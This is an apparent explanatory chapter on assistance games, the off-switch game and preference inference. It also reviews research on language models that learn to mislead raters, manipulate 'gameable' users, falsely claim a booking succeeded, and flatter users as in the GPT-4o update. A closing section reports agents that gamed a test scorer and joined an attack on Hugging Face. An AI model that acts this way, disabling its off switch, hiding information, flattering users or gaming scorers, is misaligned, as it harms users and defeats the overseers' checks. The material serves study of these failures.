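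*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalised this idea. An older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's reward function from her behaviour by assuming that she acts almost optimally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two problems with it. First, a robot that watched a person make her morning coffee and adopted the reward function it inferred would try to get coffee for itself instead of for her. Second, a person who makes coffee as efficiently as she can teaches the robot less than she could, because she never shows it where the spare supplies are.

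### One reward, and one player who knows it

An assistance game has two players, a person and a robot. It has states and transition probabilities, like an MDP, but the next state depends on both players' actions. The reward is R(s, h, a; θ), where s is the state, h is the person's action, a is the robot's action, and θ describes what the person wants. Both players know the prior distribution of θ, but only the person sees its actual value. Both try to maximize the same expected return, and both see every state and action, but the robot never sees the reward.

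For the robot, this is a POMDP whose state is the pair (s, θ). A house with 20 states and 5 possible reward functions has 100 such pairs. The robot sees s, so it is uncertain only about θ, and it updates its probabilities for θ by Bayes' rule whenever the person acts. It can learn how bad a spill is because the person knows this and her actions depend on it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies also reduces to a POMDP with a single decision-maker. The robot then needs only the current state and its belief about θ, not the whole history. But the decision-maker must choose both an action for the robot and a rule that gives the person an action for every possible θ. With 3 actions and 10 values of θ, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues,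 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the person has full information. Its method also allows for a person who isn't perfectly rational.

### Why the person should teach

Suppose a person makes two items, either paperclips or staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

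If θ is 0.49, the person gets the most from her own turn by making two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects her to do this concludes only that θ is below 0.5. It acts on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55).

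In a navigation task with simulated demonstrators, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that demonstrations chosen to teach gave the robot a better estimate of the reward than demonstrations chosen to score well. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) identify a class of assistance games in which the robot learns the person's goal in a single step if the person teaches and the robot expects teaching. A robot that assumes the person is only doing the task can't tell some goals apart, because the same actions serve them equally well.

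These solutions assume that both players follow a coordinated plan, and nobody can program the person.

### Deferring to someone who knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply the same approach to a robot that a person can switch off. The robot is considering an action with value U, which the person knows and the robot doesn't. It can bypass the switch and act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide. Suppose U is equally likely to be +3 or −2:

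| Robot's choice | If U = +3 | If U = −2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

Deferring beats the next best choice by 1. If the person decides rationally, its advantage is always

min( E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0) )

which here is min(1.5, 1) = 1. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. Her decision works like a free look at the reward. If lightning operated the switch, its verdict would say nothing about U, and deferring would have no advantage.

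### How errors and certainty weaken the incentive

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the value of U. Deferring is then worth 1.5(1 − e) − e = 1.5 − 2.5e, so its advantage disappears when she errs 40% of the time. The advantage also shrinks as the robot becomes more certain:

| Chance that U = +3 | Act | Defer, no errors | Advantage | Error rate that removes it |
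|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 40% |
| 90% | 2.5 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 6.9% |
| 99% | 2.95 | 2.97 | 0.02 | 0.67% |

When a machine is completely certain of the reward, deferring to a person is optimal only if that person never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgment is poor, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

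They also derive a formula for a person who errs more often when less is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring is

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action of value U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot would expect to lose |μ| P(C) if she overruled it at random. The opposing term, σ² E[π′(U)], is large when the robot is uncertain and her decisions respond strongly to U.

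A designer could strengthen the incentive by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but the robot would then choose worse actions, especially if it had many to choose from. The model also makes the person's decision the robot's only source of information. A robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

*The Off-Switch Game* also assumes that the robot already aims to increase the person's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that building such a robot is itself an open problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also models shutdown as an assistance game, but treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop, whose value doesn't depend on the task.

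### When each player knows something the other doesn't

So far the person has known everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let the person and the agent each see only part of the situation. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, which only she knows. The agent has obtained code for the job, and only the agent knows whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

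| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person can base her answer only on her version. On 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The overall average is 1. If the agent instead runs legacy code without asking and defers only on modern code, the average rises to 1.75. She answers as before, but she no longer blocks the legacy code that would have worked on 1.0. This is the best possible pair of policies, so the agent should sometimes act without asking even though the person is rational and the agent has exactly her goal.

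Garber and colleagues prove that the agent can always defer to the person without loss if the person's observations contain all the information in the agent's, perhaps with less noise. If the agent's observations instead contain all the information in the person's, it never needs to defer. Both results hold even if neither sees the full situation.

Between those extremes, giving the person more information can make the agent defer less. A variant of the example has three equally likely versions and two types of code:

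| Operating system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of her version, the best agent always asks, for an average payoff of 1. If she sees the full number, the best agent runs type A without asking and asks only about type B. The code then runs in every case except the one worth −5, and the average rises to 4/3. If the agent always asked, the average would be 7/6. A person on version 1.0 would refuse because the code is worth −2 on average there, and they would lose the +1 from type A.

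Communication has similarly mixed effects. If the agent can tell the person everything it sees, it can always defer without loss. But if it can send only a limited set of messages, adding one more can turn an agent that always defers into one that hardly ever does. Garber and colleagues find that giving the person more information can reduce deference even if she ignores what a request implies, and in that case it can also lower the payoff.

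The agent declines to defer only when this raises the shared payoff, which Garber and colleagues say can still be a problem because the payoff in the model may leave out some of what the person cares about. Their results assume a single round, free feedback and a shared payoff, and the researchers don't know how often situations like their examples arise in practice. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts their one-round game by giving the agent separate objectives besides the task, and proves that a small set of these objectives guarantees that the agent stays correctable.

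### Withholding information from someone whose goal the agent shares

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, ask whether such an agent would ever limit what the person sees. They call an action "observation-interfering" if another action would have the same effects and reward but give her strictly more information.

Lang and colleagues showed that RLHF can train an agent to hide a failed CUDA installation. In an assistance game, the best agent switches logging on so that the person can see whether the installation worked. Suppose it works half the time, and the person then decides whether to run an experiment worth +1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log she shouldn't run the experiment, because the average is −0.5. A log lets her run it only after a success, which raises the average to 0.5. Emmons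 and colleagues prove that an agent with no private information never needs to interfere with what the person observes.

An agent that knows more than the person may have to hide information to help her. Suppose she asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the agent knows which ones work with her other software. If six are available and two are compatible, she has a one-in-three chance of success when she picks at random from the full list. If the agent hides the four incompatible versions, she always succeeds, even if she doesn't know that it hid anything.

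If she does know the agent's policy, she can tell from the short list which versions are compatible, which she couldn't tell from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids it. If the agent could communicate with her without limits or drawbacks, it also wouldn't need to hide versions, because it could tell her which ones work. In practice, messages take time to read, and people misunderstand them.

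The agent may also interfere with what the person sees in order to learn what she wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers with fast ordinary processors, and the agent must later choose for her between one of these and a computer with graphics processors. If the agent makes one of the two look like a graphics machine, her choice reveals which type she prefers. This is interference even at the level of the whole policy, and it misleads a person who believes what she sees. She could avoid it by using her choice between the two ordinary machines as a code for the type she prefers, but few people would think of that. The problem is also solved if she and the agent can communicate freely in both directions.

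A third reason is human error. Suppose one of two command options is worth 0 and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual page gives the exact values, while a summary identifies only the better option. The person follows the Boltzmann choice rule, so she errs more often when the gap between the values looks small. With the summary, she expects a gap of 4 and earns 4 × 98.2% = 3.93 on average. With the manual, she earns ½ × 1 × 73.1% + ½ × 7 × 99.9% = 3.86 on average. The agent therefore does slightly better by showing the summary, though this result depends on the choice rule.

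Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shopper choosing among products with two attributes, one visible to her and one to the agent. The agent could steer her away from a bad product only by hiding the attribute she could see. The more information the agent had that she lacked, the stronger its incentive to hide products.

### The same behaviour can come from opposite wants

All these agents need a model of how the person's wants lead to her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour can't supply that model. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into actions, including all her biases. Suppose an owner switches the robot off every time it offers to vacuum:

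| Value of vacuuming to her | How she decides | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | Picks the better option | Obey her |
| +3 | Picks the worse option | Do the opposite |
| Anything | Presses the switch out of habit | Ignore her choice |

Every row predicts the same behaviour, so watching her longer won't show which one is right. Even knowing what she would do in every possible situation wouldn't be enough, because for any reward function, some planner turns it into exactly her behaviour. A robot that acts on one of these explanations risks at least half the worst possible regret, by the same argument that Everitt and colleagues used for corrupt rewards.

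The usual answer to such problems is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour. The explanation that she would behave this way whatever she wanted needs almost nothing else, so it is among the shortest. A sensible explanation also has to specify how strong each of her biases is. In one experiment, for example, digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that such details make the sensible explanation longer. They do show that reversing both the reward function and the planner barely changes the length, so simplicity can't distinguish what she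 wants from its exact opposite.

Their other example is a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls a confident opponent, Bob. She may want his money and be judging the odds from her cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and be judging from his confidence that his hand is better. Observers could probably tell which by watching her in other games, but they would be relying on assumptions about how people behave.

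The ambiguity could also lead to manipulation. If a system changes a person's behaviour, for instance with manipulative advertising, it can interpret the new behaviour as a sign that she likes the product. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an agent may gain from such manipulation even if it gives that interpretation a low probability, provided the new preference is easy enough to satisfy.

### What modest assumptions restore

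Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accept the impossibility result and ask how few extra assumptions are needed to infer what a person wants. They first assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, since someone who always picks the worst option is also consistent. They therefore also assume either that she is close to optimal or that the learner already knows what she wants in some tasks.

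Suppose the robot knows that its owner wants the dishes washed and doesn't want the cat bathed. If she allows the dishwashing and stops the bath, the robot can rule out that she is choosing the worse option or pressing the switch out of habit. If she decides about vacuuming in the same way, the robot can infer from a refusal that she doesn't want it.

Shah and colleagues tested both versions on simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, using a neural network to learn how these people planned. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network only approximated planning, and its inaccuracies outweighed the benefit. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with what psychologists know about human biases.

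Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a program that infers a person's preferences together with specific departures from rationality, namely false beliefs and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. A few actions often fit several explanations, so the program gives a probability for each.

### When the model of the person is wrong

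These remedies depend on assumptions that can be false. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A program that attributes her behaviour to a preference for immediate rewards might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

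More data can make such a mistake worse. Suppose a robot proposes an action that is equally likely to be worth +3 or −2, and assumes that its owner errs in 10% of her decisions, independently each time. If she approves, the robot gives a 90% chance that the action is good, so acting is worth 2.5. Asking again, and acting only if she approves, is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 2 = 2.41, so the robot acts without asking again. But if she approves everything out of politeness, her approval carries no information and the action is still as likely to be bad as good. Three such approvals would raise the robot's confidence to 99.9% without making the action any more likely to be good.

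In *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, Armstrong describes any learner of this kind as a rule that uses a history of actions and observations to assign probabilities to a list of possible reward functions. If the true reward function isn't on the list, no history can give it a positive probability. A robot whose list contains only reward functions that favour its plan will treat any use of the off switch as an error, and will have a reason to bypass the switch if it expects the person to use it.

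*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that the list may never contain the right answer. If some of a person's values can't be compared on a single scale, she has no utility function for the robot to discover, and a robot that is uncertain only about which one she has doesn't allow for her having none.

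## What language models learn from raters and scorers with limited information

Developers who train a language model on ratings usually reward it according to those ratings, rather than giving it the objective of an assistance game. The ratings may come from a hurried person, another language model or a couple of software tests.

Training on judgments from raters and scorers with limited information could produce a model that pursues approval by estimating what its judge will accept and answering to match. It could also produce a model that has only picked up habits its judges rewarded, such as writing at length or agreeing with the user. Both can earn the same reward, so developers can't tell them apart by watching the reward rise, but changing the judge might reveal the difference. For example, if raters have always favoured long answers and the developers tell the model that the next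 rater marks them down, a model that pursues approval will write less, while one with a habit of writing at length will carry on. The difference matters because a model that pursues approval can find new ways to get it in situations its training never covered.

### A well-known result and a failed replication

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that RLHF made models better at convincing people without making them more accurate. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast doubt on part of this finding. When they fixed what they consider bugs in one of the three settings and reran the training, the model became much more accurate.

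In that setting, a model reads a story of about 5,000 tokens, picks one of two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. A reward model trained on people's general preferences among chatbot answers then scores its response. Chandna and colleagues found that the original code cut each story to 482 tokens. They asked GPT-4o to compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it judged that 86–88% of the cut ones no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the story.

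In most cases, then, neither the model nor its judge could tell which answer was right. The judge's J, as defined for verifiers, was probably close to zero, so the reward could depend on little except how good the arguments sounded. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, each trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Wen and colleagues' published starting model already answered "B" 88.5% of the time.

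Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the model and its judge. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and made the model give its reasons before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, although a training curve in their appendix starts at 36% and ends at 70%. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

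Chandna and colleagues attribute the original model's behaviour entirely to the missing text, but one of their runs suggests that it wasn't the only cause. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but no longer fell while the reward rose. So restoring the full story explains why the repaired model learned to answer correctly, but something else, perhaps the newer model or the order of reasons and answer, was enough to stop the decline. They didn't test these changes separately, partly because each run with full stories took about three days on eight graphics processors.

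Another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes the original researchers' reply. They say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check a long text either, and that many companies have to cut long inputs. Chandna and colleagues answer that the original paper never mentioned these choices, and that the judges in the earlier work it drew on had other help. A judge that can't see the story is also more limited than a person who has a few minutes to search it.

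### What happened to the human raters

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part of the experiment that involved people, so their criticism addresses how the models became misleading but not whether they misled people.

Wen and colleagues' human raters judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which, and took no part in the training itself. For the questions about stories, 35 people recruited online had three minutes per answer, with access to the full story. A 5,000-token story takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. For the programming task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. The outputs came from 250 questions for each task.

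The training rewards were cheaper substitutes for such raters. For the stories, one reward model imitated judgments that people had made earlier, without a time limit, about the same kind of argument. The other was a general reward model, the one that Chandna and colleagues examined. Programs earned a reward if they passed the two simplest available tests, because students in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests per program. This reward correlated with the students' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

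| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3% | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. After the language model was trained with the task-specific reward model, the raters were wrong more than half the time.

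Careless raters probably don't explain these figures. Nobody saw the same question twice, and a correct judgment about a story paid $3 instead of $1.50. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting. Models that Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the effect.

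The programming result has held up better under criticism than the others. The original code truncated about a third of the programming problems and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

Wen and colleagues suggest that their model may have learned to predict and exploit the tests that people write. But it could have simply learned a habit of writing programs that handle simple inputs, since training rewarded such programs and the student raters mostly tried simple inputs. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program. For the stories, the trained model wrote more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence, which it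 could learn to do without estimating who would read them.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code on a secret cue, but it did no better than chance on these models. This also fits the habit explanation, though the detector may have missed something. The experiment did not test whether telling the models about their raters changed their answers, so it gives no specific evidence that they pursued approval.

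### Habits that suit one judge

Developers increasingly use language models as judges because they cost less than people. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning can easily exploit such judges on mathematics problems if the judges get no example verdicts.

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, scored a model's attempts to reply as a person would. The model learned to write very long replies, repeat earlier turns word for word, restate details for no reason and offer several alternative replies in parentheses. When the researchers filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, the model found others. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge not used in training.

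The model appears to have learned habits suited to one judge. The test is incomplete, though, because nobody told the model that the judge had changed. A model that pursued approval but still expected the small judge would have written the same replies.

Training can also turn a judge's slight preference into a fixed rule. Suppose a judge gives one kind of answer 0.60 on average and an equally good kind 0.55. With a KL penalty of strength β = 0.01, the best policy multiplies the odds of the favoured kind by exp(0.05/0.01), or about 148. If the two kinds were equally common at the start, the other now makes up less than 1% of answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes a similar effect, where a doubt shared by several judges becomes a refusal in the model trained on them. Using a panel of judges doesn't remove the problem if its members have the same doubt.

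### Users who reward bad advice

A model usually has little information about a paid rater, so training can teach it only what works on raters in general. Users reveal much more about themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a model can use this information. Chandna, Carroll and their co-authors accept in their critique that training on user feedback can teach models to mislead people.

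Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down verdicts from simulated users. Another language model played the users and predicted their verdicts. After each round of conversations, the algorithm made responses like the well-rated ones more likely and responses like the badly rated ones less likely. There were four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings:

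| Conversation | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Good news about the booking, which had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky act | A good experience after choosing to do it | To leave out the drawbacks |
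| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

The booking task is the closest to the CUDA example. The user can't see the booking system's error message and tends to give a bad rating if the model mentions it. Deceptive inflation therefore gets the model better ratings, at least until the user arrives at the airport and finds out that the booking failed.

At first every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. Because this is unrealistic for conversations about personal problems, Williams and colleagues then made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful responses could win their approval. These users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes and to give the others appropriate advice.

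A small minority can have this effect because the model can tell the two groups apart. Suppose a gameable user gives +1 for encouragement and −1 for sensible advice, and everyone else does the reverse. With 2% gameable users, the average ratings are:

- Encourage everyone: 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96
- Give everyone sensible advice: 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96
- Encourage only gameable users: 1

Targeting gameable users improves the average rating by only 0.04 over sensible advice, but it changes each gameable user's rating by 2. Once the model can recognise these users, training can change its responses to them without losing other users' approval. The effect showed little sign of weakening when the share of gameable users was even smaller, and it remained when the descriptions no longer called them gullible.

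Adding standard safety data, even as 75% of the training examples, reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped claiming success and instead learned to discourage people from travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch. Public tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no difference between the trained models and the original, and showed none at all with 2% gameable users.

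This model's advice changed with the description of the user, so it had learned more than a single habit to repeat with everybody. But training had rewarded it for treating the two groups differently, so it could have learned a separate habit for each. The harmful behaviour also carried over to similar conversations, and often to different kinds of conversation, which suggests a more general tendency to please users.

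Williams and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by having a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, which it had not done during training. Its reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes included an explicit plan to deceive the user for the user's own good. The reasoning describes a strategy, but the model may not have followed it, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, and the model also produced justifications when asked for them afterwards. Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion. The evidence shows that the model learned habits that depend on the user, but not whether it pursued approval.

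The larger limitation is that no real person took part. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated users who enjoyed taking bad advice are especially artificial. They obtained similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to show whether longer contact makes manipulation worse.

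### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A few months later, feedback from users became part of the reward in an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update, which the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later.

OpenAI already combined several reward signals, such as whether answers were correct, helpful and safe. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and gave it fresher data. The updated model flattered users and, more seriously, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

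OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new signal based on it probably added to the shift. In a post a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

OpenAI's standard evaluations before release generally looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which compare how small groups of users react to different versions, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though many of their concerns were about tone and style. OpenAI put more weight on the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

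One weakness of the A/B tests was that their measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the company had just added to the reward. If users reward flattery, a model that learns to flatter them will also do well on these tests. The expert testers provided a separate source of evidence, like the decoupled feedback that Everitt and colleagues recommend for corrupt rewards.

A single deployment can show that an update as a whole changed a model's behaviour. The problem appeared with the new version, and OpenAI reports that the earlier version gave more balanced answers. The deployment also shows that a company's tests can miss a change that users notice within days. It can't show which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI names three changes, and separating their effects could take eight versions of the model, one for each combination. Even testing the claim that the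 thumbs signal made things worse would require a comparison with the same update minus that signal, which the company's account doesn't include.

The episode also does not show that GPT-4o pursued approval. Learned habits of agreement and reassurance would explain everything OpenAI describes, and the company reports no test of whether the model adjusted its answers to what it expected a user to reward.

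### Judging after the consequences

Users who approve a false booking confirmation do so because they haven't tried to travel yet. One remedy is to ask for the rating later, but waiting for real consequences is slow, and some may be harmful. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang and colleagues (2025) instead show the evaluator a simulated outcome of the model's advice before asking for a rating. The training algorithm can stay the same.

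Take a shopper who asks whether a laptop has a certain port, when it doesn't. Suppose that an honest "no" gets a rating of 0.4 and a false "yes" gets 1, because the shopper is pleased. If the simulation then shows the shopper unable to plug in a screen, the rating for the false answer drops to −1. Let d be the chance that the simulation reveals the missing port. The false answer's average rating is

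(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−1) = 1 − 2d

With immediate feedback, d is 0 and the false answer is rated higher. It is still rated higher when d is 0.2, with an average of 0.6. The honest answer is rated higher only when d is above 0.3.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in which a model advises people, first with simulated evaluators and then with human participants. They report that it left users significantly better off than RLHF with immediate feedback did, and that satisfaction remained high. They also found evidence that the improvement carried over from one task to another.

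The gain depends on what the simulation can reveal. If it assumes the chatbot was right that the laptop has the port, the simulated purchase goes well and the false answer keeps its high rating. If the port matters only after a year, simulating the first week won't expose the error. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long processes with many stages, and suggest simulations that adapt to the context and the user.

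Training on simulated outcomes also gives the model a new judge to exploit, like the frozen model in Farquhar and colleagues' loan task.

The model may have acquired better habits from ratings that favoured useful advice, or it may pursue approval and have learned that good advice now gets more of it. The results fit both explanations, but the model's behaviour would differ between them if it could recognise cases in which the evaluator would never learn of a bad outcome.

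### When the agent doesn't know how it will be scored

In these experiments the judge had too little information about the model's work. The problem was reversed in July 2026, when agents built on OpenAI's models were taking a cybersecurity test and knew too little about its automatic scorer. Hundreds of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what the agents did and why. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI for six days, along with a researcher from Redwood Research. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models.

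Each agent was supposed to work alone. The test's designers had unintentionally included some tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way, and many agents were given one. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and many of them looked for a general way to get a passing score. Within hours they could produce the answer the scorer checked for. They believed this wasn't enough, because a paper about the test had led them to expect a second check on how they got the answer. OpenAI had not put that check in place, so their answers would have passed.

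The agents therefore spent days trying to satisfy or defeat a check that didn't exist. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to find information about the scorer. METR concludes that they seemed to want this information more than correct solutions to steal. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood also reports that learning how to trick or tamper with the scorer was the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning. Other reasons included finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining shared resources.

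This is stronger evidence that models pursue a favourable verdict than anything in the experiments with raters. A habit that past scorers had rewarded would not by itself lead agents to investigate a new scorer, or to change their plans because of a rule they had read about. The agents acted on their beliefs about the scorer even when those beliefs were false. The task instructions may have contributed, since they stated that any other way of reaching the answer would fail.

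Some of the behaviour still looks like habit. The agents tried to disguise their recorded actions but showed little concern that a scorer might read their reasoning, which would have exposed them. METR isn't sure why, but suggests one possibility, that OpenAI tries not to train on its models' written reasoning, so the agents may have learned that scorers ignore it. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which doesn't fit an agent that wants only its own passing score. An OpenAI researcher suggested that earlier training to work with other agents might explain why they followed one another's requests, but the investigators didn't examine this.

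An agent can want a scorer's approval without wanting to deceive people. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and METR found that when they reasoned about altering records, they were thinking about the automatic scorer. But the agents joined the attack even though they understood that it was unethical and outside their task.

The investigation did not cover how training produced this behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also couldn't run the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI had shut down, so nobody outside the company could test whether changing the scoring rule changed the agents' behaviour. OpenAI removed some details of the model's training from the published report.

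The evidence about motives has weaknesses. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on AI agents to read most of the material. These AI readers made mistakes and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.
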